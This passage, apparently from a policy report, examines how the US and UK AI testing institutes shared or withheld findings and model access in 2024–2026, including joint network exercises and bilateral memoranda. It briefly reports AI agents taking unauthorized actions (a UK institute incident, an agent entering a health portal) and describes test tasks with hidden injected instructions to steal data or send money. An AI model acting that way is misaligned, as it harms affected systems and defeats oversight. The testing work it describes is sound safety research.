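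The number of models the request affected is also uncertain. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly treated the request as Anthropic's second refusal within a month, but other accounts of Politico's report identify only Mythos 5.1 as a model Anthropic had withheld. It is also unclear whether the UK institute had the three September models before they went on sale.

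The official was partly right to tell Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". By late September, an executive order had for more than three months provided for the US government to preview certain new models before any other "trusted partner" received them. The White House published the order at the start of June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. RUSI notes that the preview was voluntary and that a classified threshold determined which models it covered.

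But Politico described more than a first look. A developer could give US agencies a first look by sending them a model a day before British testers. Under the September request, it had to wait until the Americans had finished. "Every new frontier model" was also too broad, unless the official meant only models since June. British testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, when the executive order was at most a few days old. The request was a change for the UK institute, which was used to testing models before release, even if Washington saw it as applying an old rule.

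British officials played down the effect. The government said in a statement that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and with leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain had little to gain from a public argument because it could not compel either the companies or the White House.

### The October reversal and its limits

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give the UK institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

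The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a speech in London that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph credited the reversal to his lobbying. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives to talk.

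The institute's access to Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence that the reversal had taken effect. Politico had named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, as the companies that received the request, so Google might have supplied the model anyway. Narayan did not list the other models. He spoke of Britain working to "retain" its access, and The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

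Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which fits the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. It may have lasted longer, because the request was already in place when Politico learned of it. The reported reversal came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1, and it is unclear whether the wait for that model ended even then.

| Model | Launch | What is public about British access |
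|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Tested before launch |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | In use at the institute by late July |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Withheld before launch; no public sign of later supply |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested before launch |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | No confirmation of early access |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Autumn | Under test by 12 October |
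| GPT-6.2 Astra | Autumn or winter | Results published in December; timing of access unclear |

The last row is the best evidence of a real recovery. The institute's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra showed that it could again obtain a recent OpenAI model, but they did not establish whether it had received the model before other customers or whether Anthropic had also resumed early access.

Neither government has published the terms of the reversal. The White House seems to have withdrawn an objection without promising access. Each developer can still refuse, and the United States may still review models first under the June executive order. If American and British testers can now work at the same time, the British institute has recovered most of what it lost. It has recovered less if the Americans have only agreed to finish sooner and its testers must still wait for them, and a slow review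 could leave them no time to test before a launch.

### Why the White House may have asked

The official explanation is reasonable for models that are good at hacking. If a model can find software flaws faster than people can, US agencies with early access could use it to find and repair flaws in American systems before anyone else had the same tool. The request came from the office responsible for national cyber policy, at a time of repeated break-ins by AI agents. On 23 September, the day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into files on a government health portal in June. American officials may also have been thinking of the UK institute's own incident in July, although none has publicly given it as a reason.

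However, delaying British access protects American systems only from the extra risk that British testers create. The institute might leak a model or lose control of an agent, but it was not planning to attack American networks. It had also found flaws in earlier American models that the developers then fixed, so excluding it could leave a new model less secure at launch. Once a model is on general sale, keeping it from British testers protects nobody, because attackers can already use it.

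Allies have a claim to early access for the same reason. Narayan said in October that two British government pilots had used frontier AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. If the United States can patch its systems before a model launches and Britain has to wait, British systems will be less prepared when attackers get the model. A wait of a few days might be a fair compromise, but the case for waiting weeks is much weaker, unless American agencies find something so serious that they need the time to repair it.

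The Financial Times reported that British officials feared a more lasting protectionist shift among American AI companies. If protectionism means shielding companies from foreign competitors, it is an unconvincing explanation for the limits, because the UK institute does not sell a rival model and the companies were giving up free expert testing. They also risked losing foreign customers if Washington regularly restricted models, and OpenAI had already objected to the government's handling of GPT-5.6.

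A preference for American security over that of allies fits the evidence better. The official who spoke to Politico began the explanation with "Because they're American companies", and the June order had treated British and Chinese testers the same. McBride similarly thought that Washington increasingly saw its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

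That argument raises the suspicion that Washington wanted to put pressure on British diplomacy. On his trip to the United Nations that week, Burnham had presented Britain as an "honest broker" and called for a single set of global principles and standards for AI. Trump, whom he met on 22 September, dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Politico's report appeared two days after the meeting. Britain had also been building ties elsewhere for months. In April its technology secretary announced plans to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

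The US government had used technology cooperation as leverage before. When it suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal in December 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said Britain had to make substantial progress in trade talks before the deal could resume, according to SITA's *Washington pozastavil implementáciu technologickej dohody s Britániou*. But the US made that demand publicly, and no demand accompanied the request about models. Anthropic had also withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks before the United Nations meeting.

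Britain also did not publicly give up its plans in exchange for the reversal. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, the group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain may have made a private concession, but there is little public evidence for this beyond the timing.

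Anthropic's own caution may explain much of the Mythos 5.1 case. The government had shut off foreign access to the company's two newest models within three days of their launch. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the government had put it on a supply-chain blacklist, due to take effect later in 2026, in a separate dispute over military uses of its models. The safest course with Mythos 5.1 was to start with American organizations and wait for officials to approve others. OpenAI had not had the same experience, which could explain why British testers received GPT-6 Astra in the same week.

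Caution about the institute is a less likely explanation for the restriction, because Anthropic kept the model from every organization outside the United States, including ones that had never had an incident like the one in July. Anthropic did have a reason to worry about lending the institute a successor to Mythos 5, which had taken most of the unauthorized actions in that incident.

Officials on both sides confirmed the request, and Anthropic's caution cannot explain it. The most likely explanation is that the White House wanted time to secure American systems and gave little weight to how the delay would harm an ally, while Anthropic was already unwilling to move ahead of the government. The date of the request would help test this. If the White House made it before 1 September, Anthropic may simply have been complying.

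### Testing without the newest model

The September request, as reported, left the US institute free to send its British counterpart a score, a transcript or a warning about Mythos 5.1, and the UK institute free to share what it had learned from earlier models. The two governments could have kept exchanging findings, but the exchange would soon have become one-sided because only one of them would have had the newest models.

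The first difficulty is that findings can go out of date quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI released six models between 1 and 22 September. In the UK institute's simulated supply-chain attacks, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to more than a quarter of runs for GPT-6 Astra. A tester whose access had stopped at GPT-5.5 could have accurately reported a rate of zero to an ally. The ally would have learned nothing about how the model that companies were about to use behaved.

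An institute without the model could still share testing software, private test questions and results on Chinese models that anyone can download. These are useful, but an ally with the newest models can run the tests itself, and after a few exchanges it has less reason to ask for the results. A lasting American head start would reverse the situation of June 2024, when the US institute had to rely on British results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

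The British institute would also become worse at judging what the Americans told it. If the US institute reported that a new model had failed a difficult hacking task, British staff could ask questions about the test but could not repeat it. They would lose practice at testing new models, because the methods that get the best performance from one model often need adjusting for the next.

The limits would affect safeguard testing even sooner. The British work with OpenAI in 2025 depended on access to unfinished safeguards. A tester who receives the product only at launch can still find flaws, but by then customers and attackers have it too. The developer has less reason to spend time with that tester, who has fewer unpublished findings to share.

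An interruption of a few weeks does limited damage, since the institute can catch up on the next model. The longer-term risk is greater for models that companies use internally before releasing them. In a letter that Burnham cited on 30 November, the institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it remained highly uncertain (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). It was concerned partly because companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. To check this itself, the institute would need access to the systems doing that work before companies release them.

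## Sharing in wider groups of friendly states

Both institutes also belong to a ten-member network of government testers: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members have run three joint testing exercises and published much about each member's role in them. There is no public evidence that they used an unreleased model or exchanged a security-sensitive finding.

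### An American founder and a British coordinator

In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US government credits its own institute with founding the network. The US institute led the first testing exercise with the British and Singaporean institutes, but its role then shrank. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to work out each member's role. It finds that the only US contribution to the second exercise, in February 2025, was to comment on the cyber analysis, and that the US took no part in the third, that July. The Trump administration was reorganizing the institute during those months, which may be the reason.

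The Americans stayed in the network, though. In December 2025 they hosted its meeting in San Diego, after which the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later NIST wrote that the US institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

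American methods also remained influential. The network's first guide to best practice, NAAIMES (2026), builds on earlier NIST guidance and is meant for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not develop. Members finished it around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's best performance and keep useful logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The US and UK had put a shared approach to evaluations first on their list in April 2024, and ten members of the network now had a public version of one.

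### Three exercises on released models

The table draws on the roles that Adan and colleagues recorded.

| Exercise | Models | Subjects | Members that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, including general knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Harmful requests in ten languages; cyber | Singapore, Japan, UK, Australia |
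| July 2025 | Unnamed open and closed models | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cyber | Singapore, UK, Australia, France, South Korea, EU |

Anyone could already download the models named in the table. In the third exercise, members replaced the models' names with letters. One of the two models tested on fraud and leaks was closed, but it was probably on sale, because its developer had described its language abilities. Both models in the cyber tests were openly released.

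Cyber was the only subject in the three exercises that clearly overlapped with the dangerous-capability evaluations of Sonnet and o1. None of the exercises covered biological weapons.

For the language tests in the second exercise, Singapore ran more than 6,000 translated prompts through two models. An AI model scored the answers, and people from the participating institutes checked them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) does not list the United States among the participants on its cover.

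Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the third exercise in *International Joint Testing Exercise* as the largest the members had run. For the part on fraud and leaks, they adapted 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks asked an AI agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or website the agent read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send money. Other requests were vague or carried a risk the user had not noticed. The agent passed if it behaved safely, which could mean refusing, ignoring the hidden instruction or asking the user a question.

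The closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller open model about 23%. The tools were simulated, so agents could not send real money. The members warned that they had run each combination of model and language only once and were mainly interested in the methods.

In the cyber part, the British, Australian and EU testers used the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, the public benchmark from the American tests of Sonnet and o1, and 79 easier tasks from InterCode, another public benchmark. They gave each model ten attempts at every task, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Removing a tool or rewording the agent's instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the computing budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) produced almost no extra successes.

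The US institute did not take part, but the testers used code it had written to run Cybench on Inspect, the British framework.

### How much depended on the tester

The exercises showed that testers could get different results from the same model, or even from the same transcript. In six of the ten languages in the second exercise, people who checked the automated scores disagreed with more than 5% of them. For Japanese the rate was 18.9%, according to Adan and colleagues. In the third, members used two AI models as judges, whose scores differed from people's on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The AI judges were usually more lenient. An institute that relied on one of them could therefore have rated an agent as safer than an institute that had people review the same records.

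Seah and colleagues found that human reviewers also handled unclear cases differently. Some forced a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked the case as impossible to judge. This could change a country's results, because members calculated the pass rate as passes divided by all tasks. A reviewer who marked ten doubtful passes as impossible to judge would have lowered the rate by about six percentage points (10/156).

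Local knowledge helped reviewers interpret scores that might have been misleading on their own. The smaller model seemed eight points safer in Farsi than in English on tasks about sensitive information. Canadian reviewers found that it often failed to use the translated tools, so it could not finish the harmful task even when it tried. They expected it to become less safe in Farsi as its skills improved.

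The members also made mistakes in combining their work. The closed model's pass rate on the English tasks is 57% in the Canadian chapter but 60% in the French chapter, possibly because the French team left out the tasks that nobody could judge. In the cyber analysis, a higher "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E and had little effect on Model F, but the list of key findings swaps the two models. The American and British institutes had made a similar mistake with o1's cyber score, so such errors are not a sign that the larger group was less careful.

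### Full transcripts without known secrets

The network's members routinely shared transcripts. For fraud and leaks, Singapore ran the main tests and sent the results to the other institutes, whose staff judged the agents' actions step by step. Staff from Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the cyber tests that British, Australian and EU testers had run. By contrast, there is no public evidence that the American and British institutes exchanged their transcripts from testing o1.

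These transcripts were not very sensitive, because most of the tests were public. By reading the transcripts, members found that the instructions for one InterCode task named the wrong file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

Adan and colleagues report that France supplied an internal cyber benchmark in the second exercise. This was probably the most sensitive known contribution, but they do not describe the benchmark's contents, and it may have been no more dangerous than a public one. For the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Singapore ran them.

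There is no documented record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Adan and colleagues point out that the reports don't make clear whether the two countries chose not to or were unable to. Distrust probably doesn't explain Canada's role, since Canada has shared intelligence with Britain and the United States for decades. Both countries depended on other institutes for results, as the US institute had in June 2024.

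### The UK–Australia memorandum

Britain has also made agreements with individual members of the network. On 25 May 2026, Kanishka Narayan and Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, signed a memorandum between the UK institute and its new Australian counterpart. The Australian Government published an overview, and DSIT's announcement, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, adds some details. The table compares these two documents with the British summary of the April 2024 memorandum.

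| Subject | US and UK, April 2024 | UK and Australia, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Sharing "across the breadth of their activities" | Sharing on frontier capabilities, risks, testing practice and research findings |
| Joint testing | At least one test of a publicly accessible model | No specific commitment |
| Staff | "Explore" exchanges | "Open the door" to exchanges, in the British announcement only |
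| Other countries | Seek similar partnerships | Support the international network |
| Limits on sharing | National laws, regulations and contracts | No mention |

The Australian terms look slightly narrower, because the two governments listed subjects instead of promising to share across all their activities. But the list includes capabilities and risks, so it could cover findings about dangerous models. DSIT also said the institutes would track how AI could be used in cyber attacks. As in 2024, neither government mentioned a deadline, a procedure for classified findings or a duty to report any particular result.

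The governments have published only summaries, so the lack of any reference to contracts probably means little. A memorandum could not release the UK institute from its confidentiality agreements with developers in any case.

Australia's institute was still being set up. The American institute was at the same stage in April 2024, and the UK institute gave it results for an unreleased model within three months. No comparable transfer to Australia is public. The Australian institute may have received results without an announcement, or it may not have been ready to use them.

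Other pairs within the network have concentrated on research. Canada and the UK institute signed a $1 million partnership in July 2025 to fund work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Australia also signed a memorandum with Canada and published the full text as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). Since Australia released only an overview of its agreement with the UK, the decision to withhold the full text may have been the UK government's.

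### Group size and purpose

The public record fits the idea that the findings governments share become less sensitive as a group grows. In late 2024, American and British staff tested o1 together before its release. Around the same time, they tested Llama 3.1 with Singapore, months after Meta had made the model public.

One good reason to expect such a pattern is that the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each government receiving a finding has a 2% chance of leaking it, and leaks are independent, the risk is 2% with one recipient and about 17% with nine (1 − 0.98⁹). A government that sends a finding to the whole group must also be comfortable sharing it with the member it trusts least, and it may need the developer's permission for every recipient.

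The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, has proposed a similar rule. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information from biology tests into what companies should make public, what they should disclose only to trusted expert networks and what they should keep private. The forum would allow wider sharing only when there was high confidence that it was safe.

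The network's exercises are a weak test of whether a group's size affects sharing, because the members designed them to compare methods. Even two members could have done the same work without exchanging secrets. Size also doesn't explain the differences between the exercises, since France contributed its internal benchmark to the second, in which more members had a documented role than in the first. The network had ten members both before and after it dropped "safety" from its name, so growth cannot have caused its narrower focus. The American move away from the word "safety" is a more likely cause.

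The network's purpose therefore explains the published exercises better than its size does. Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States also belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with New Zealand, which shows that a group of five countries can exchange much more sensitive material if its members set it up to do so. Size may still have influenced the founders' choice of measurement science, since ten governments would have struggled to agree on rules for handling secrets.

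Some people thought the two institutes could share more with the network. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argued that they should share certain kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Members had not settled the matter a year later. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the question of what evaluators should share as still open after the San Diego meeting.

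In July 2026 the Canadian institute proposed an approach to sharing in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post published by Canada's industry department (ISED). Evaluators would keep jailbreak methods from the public but could send them securely to trusted parties, including the developer and members of the network. Carefully vetted recipients could also see dangerous test questions if they needed them for a legitimate purpose. The British and American institutes had already exchanged a private jailbreak in 2024. The Canadian proposal would extend that practice to as many as ten members, but there is no public evidence that the network has adopted it.

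## What passed between the institutes and what held the rest back

The American and British institutes shared testing software, some results on an unreleased model and at least one working jailbreak. Nobody outside the two governments can confirm that the institutes exchanged full transcripts or private test questions. Anthropic, possibly at the White House's request, refused to give British testers Mythos 5.1 before its release. This is the only confirmed refusal, and it did not come from the US institute.

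Two entries in the "withheld" column below concern the public, not the other institute.

| | Confirmed shared | Confirmed withheld | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing software and methods | The British Inspect framework and the American additions to AgentDojo | No known case | How much each institute taught the other about elicitation |
| Private test questions | No certain case | No known case | Whether US staff received The Last Ones or only results from it |
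| Headline scores | British results on the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | British biology scores for Sonnet and o1, from the public | Whether the US institute saw those biology scores |
| Full transcripts | No known case | No known case | Whether either institute read the other's o1 transcripts |
| Details of safeguard failures | A private British jailbreak for Sonnet, by October 2024 | The identity of the attacks on Sonnet, from the public | Which of the flaws found in 2025 each institute reported to the other |
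| Access to the model | Sonnet and o1 before release, through the developers | Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026 | Whether British testers ever received Mythos 5.1 |

The lack of known refusals between the institutes is weak evidence that they shared openly. An institute may credit an ally when it uses the ally's finding, but it has no reason to announce that it refused a request. Even the confirmed transfers became public almost by chance, one in a company's safety document and the other in a description of test methods. The institutes probably shared more than the table shows, and they may also have refused some requests.

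The UK institute gave the US institute both of the specific unpublished findings that are known to have been shared. The US institute must also have shared some results in 2024, because the two institutes interpreted their findings together. But there is no public example of it giving the UK institute a particular unpublished finding about an American model.

How dangerous a finding was also does not fully explain whether the institutes shared it. A working jailbreak is among the most sensitive items in the table, yet British staff gave one to the Americans. They had written it themselves, so they probably needed no one else's permission, and the Americans could use it at once. Transcripts, by contrast, contain a developer's model outputs and take many hours to read.

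### Why the rest stayed where it was

Contracts with developers were probably the most common limit on the exchange, although no company is publicly known to have blocked a particular transfer. The 2025 safeguard tests come closest to showing the developers' control, because OpenAI and Anthropic received findings from both institutes and decided what to tell the public.

British ministers have cited commercial interests even when declining to say which models the UK institute tests. When an MP or peer asked in March 2026 about its assessment of Grok, xAI's chatbot, AI minister Kanishka Narayan refused to give a "running commentary" because of "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that he had used the same wording in January about models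 from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Yet when critics asked about Mythos 5.1 in September, the government readily pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra. Ministers seem less concerned about these sensitivities when naming a model helps the government.

The two states had no right to share the information, so more trust between them would not have removed this obstacle. A contract naming the other institute as a permitted recipient would have helped more.

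The institutes withheld much more from the public than from each other because the findings could teach attackers. In their November 2024 report on Sonnet, they published how often known attacks worked but did not identify the attacks, although British staff had shared a private one with the Americans. The institutes already trusted each other enough to share that attack, but publishing it would still have been unsafe. The UK institute's loss of control over AI agents in July 2026 gave American officials a reason to worry about carelessness and to hesitate before sending it dangerous material, though none has said that the incident had this effect.

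The clearest example of classification is the o1 test, in which NSA experts read American transcripts and the institutes published nothing about the experts' opinions. Such reviews later became routine at the US institute, CAISI. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed classified testing, and said that experts from other agencies regularly gave feedback. A British colleague would need a clearance and a secure computer system to read any classified findings from these tests.

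Greater trust would have helped more with classification than with any other obstacle. Each government sets its own secrecy rules and can give the other access to classified material, as both did for signals intelligence in 1946. They would still have needed time to give staff security clearances and connect the two offices.

The White House's September 2026 request is the best example of national priority. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which in June had joined another White House office in asking OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the June request as the first time the government had pre-emptively asked an American AI company to restrict a launch.

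An official justified the September request by saying that the developers were American, and did not accuse the British of anything. A government may want to go first even when it fully trusts an ally. The reversal in October fits this explanation, since British testers were unlikely to have become more trustworthy in under three weeks. More likely, British lobbying had made it politically harder to keep an ally waiting.

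The rules for priority access were also secret. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind his June executive order. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gave the federal government priority access to new models. Without the text, outsiders cannot know how long a review may last or whether an ally can join it.

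Sometimes the institutes lacked people and time. During the o1 test, the UK institute could not read all its transcripts or find the upper limit of the model's cyber abilities. The US institute had a smaller staff and, by 2026, unstable leadership. Transformer reports that the White House removed the institute's new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job that April. His successor resigned after a few months, and by November the institute still had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

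Turnover of this kind can damage an informal exchange, which depends on a few people knowing whom to call. Trust between institutes does not make up for a lack of staff, but institutes that trust each other's results can save work by dividing up the tests, as they may have done with OpenAI's products in 2025.

### Washington could withdraw more than London could

In June 2026 a peer told the House of Lords that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off foreign users of Mythos and Fable, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain had nothing comparable to withdraw, since the leading models came mostly from American companies. It could offer skilled testers, private tests and results in return.

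The UK institute's findings are valuable but hard to use as leverage. When British testers find a flaw in an American product, they tell the developer, which can fix it for every customer, so the United States benefits even if it sends nothing back. If the UK institute withheld a finding to put pressure on Washington, it would leave British users exposed too. The US government, however, can keep a model from British testers and lose only an extra team looking for flaws.

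Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that it would be good for the United States to be able to do what the British institute does. But the people deciding on access paid little attention even to their own testers. The US institute seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order, and its head was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among people close to the president, and British test results were unlikely to have more.

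On 8 July Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, raised the imbalance with Narayan at a hearing, saying that the United States "has delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks". Narayan did not dispute this, according to the transcript in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Byrne was speaking about the UK as a whole, so the exchange does not establish that the UK institute had lost access in June.

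Narayan replied with what he called a "ladder of strategic leverage", in which Britain would secure enough of the inputs it could not make, then find more suppliers, then build its own technology in a few chosen fields, including trust and safety. His main example was computer chips, where one supplier can partly replace another. Testing is different because a tester needs access to GPT-6 Astra to find out what it can do. Access to a competitor's model is no substitute, and most of the competitors are also American.

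The day before the hearing, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) challenged the government's approach. Computer Weekly reported that the MPs cited the June order as evidence that Britain could not rely on allies and criticized the idea that a country can be sovereign through leverage alone. In Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*, Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, warned that Britain's scientific strengths "may not be sufficient" to secure access to some technologies. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* describes a similar warning from academics.

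These warnings concerned British science and the wider economy. The UK institute was in a stronger position than a typical university or company because developers wanted its help, but it still lost access to Mythos 5.1 two months later. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed the most advanced models.

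American policy was also hard to predict. After the Commerce Department lifted the June export controls, Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety. Access that may disappear without notice is less useful to a testing institute than access on known terms, because work such as the 2025 safeguard tests takes months.

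### Little testimony from those involved

No current or former member of either institute appears to have publicly described a typical exchange. Outsiders do not know what a shared finding looked like, who could read it or how long it took to arrive.

In the Lords debate on 16 June, four days after the export order, a peer sought an assurance that the UK institute could work closely with its American counterparts. According to Hansard, the minister praised the institute and said that the government was "in touch with the US Government". She did not say whether the two institutes were in touch with each other. When another member asked about lifting the export controls, she said it was not for her to discuss American decisions. She also told the House that the institute publishes its findings so that others can see them, but it publishes only some of them.

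Narayan was more open about Britain's relations with the developers. In August he told Sandle, a Reuters journalist, that the institute had early access to almost every frontier model, though within weeks that was out of date for one company.

Byrne's committee asked in July to meet the UK institute but received no confirmation until September, when the institute proposed a date during the parliamentary recess for party conferences. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, Byrne (2026) complained that this was not how public bodies should work with Parliament. The committee was investigating AI's effects on business and work, so it might not have asked about the Americans anyway.

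American politicians focused on their own government's secrecy. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) raised concerns about the process, transparency and strategic effect of recent decisions on access to models, and noted that the Commerce Department had not at first disclosed the security concern behind the June order. That same month, members of Congress began asking why the US institute had stopped publishing its assessments, the Associated Press reports. Two former officials later told the AP anonymously that the institute's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They come closest to being inside sources on how the US institute works, but the article includes nothing from them about the exchange with Britain.

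### Close sharing out of sight

The two governments may have shared more than the thin record shows. A warning about a model's hacking abilities could pass between the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, without either institute mentioning it.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. NSA experts had read the o1 transcripts and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre had supported early British cyber testing, so both agencies had something to discuss. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the UK institute's interim director, according to Transformer. Hindustan Times reported that the US institute kept coordinating with other agencies after its public reports stopped in June 2026. The British jailbreak of 2024 was an earlier example of sensitive material changing hands without an announcement.

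The Kimi K3 report is more persuasive, because the two institutes could hardly have produced it within a week of the model's release if they had stopped talking after the o1 report. Some working contact must have continued during the 19 months without a joint report, though it didn't necessarily include secrets about American models.

But if a developer's contract restricts a result to the US government, sending it to Britain through an intelligence agency's secure channel would still breach the contract. Narayan's lobbying for access to the models also suggests that whatever Britain was receiving privately was not a good enough substitute.

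The intelligence channel may have bypassed the US institute as well. Hindustan Times reported that a White House national-security memo in June mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not the institute. If the NSA was briefing GCHQ while the two institutes exchanged little, the allies were sharing closely, but little of that sharing was due to the 2024 memorandum.

Hidden sharing is most plausible for cyber findings, because both intelligence agencies have expert staff and have long worked together. It is less plausible for safeguard failures, because the developer has to fix them and both institutes already report them to the developer.

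Parliament could learn more without publishing any secrets. Times Higher Education reports that the science committee suggested the government share information about Britain's sovereign capabilities in confidence with the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees GCHQ. The Intelligence and Security Committee could ask in private whether American findings reach British testers in time to be useful, and publish only the answer.

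## What the case implies for states that trust each other less

Many proposals for controlling AI internationally assume that governments will warn each other when a model becomes dangerous. The American and British experience looks like bad news for them. The pessimistic argument has five steps:

1. The United States and Britain are about as close as two states get, yet their institutes seem to have shared only part of what they found.
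2. The US government could interrupt British testers' access to new models, and in 2026 it did.
3. Rivals trust each other less than these allies do, so they will share less.
4. An international regime for dangerous AI needs governments to pool their test results.
5. Such a regime would therefore starve for lack of information.

### How well the premises hold up

The institutes probably kept some findings from each other, though the public record is too thin to prove it. Distrust would explain only part of this, because developers' contracts probably also limited what the institutes could share. Rival states would face the same obstacle, but governments could reduce it by writing an exception for urgent warnings into those contracts or into law. What the two allies shared under such contracts is therefore a poor measure of how much trust states need to warn each other.

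Washington still had power over British access after the October reversal, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted as a softer American stance on international safety work. But Britain was vulnerable to this power because it has no major AI developer of its own, while China has several. If the United States withheld every American model from Chinese testers, they could still test Chinese models and report what they found. If each state tested its own companies' models, neither would need access across borders, but neither could check the other's results by repeating the tests.

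The United States can already check some Chinese results. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and the American and British institutes assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its release without Beijing's help. Chinese testers cannot do the same with an American model whose developer keeps the weights private. This imbalance could make China more eager to exchange findings, or the United States less willing to do so.

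Rivals will very likely share less than allies, but they may need a formal channel more, because allies have so many other ways to talk. The US and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages between them took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. An analysis in War on the Rocks argues that arms control is possible both when international relations are tense and when they are better. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of a 2026 book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can help adversaries reach an agreement.

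Whether states need to pool results depends on the purpose of the regime. Short warnings might be enough if the aim is to prevent accidents. But if governments want to limit models' capabilities, each will want evidence that the others' models stay below the limit. That requires much more detail, and the history of arms control is good reason to doubt that rivals would provide it.

### Monitoring that reveals too much

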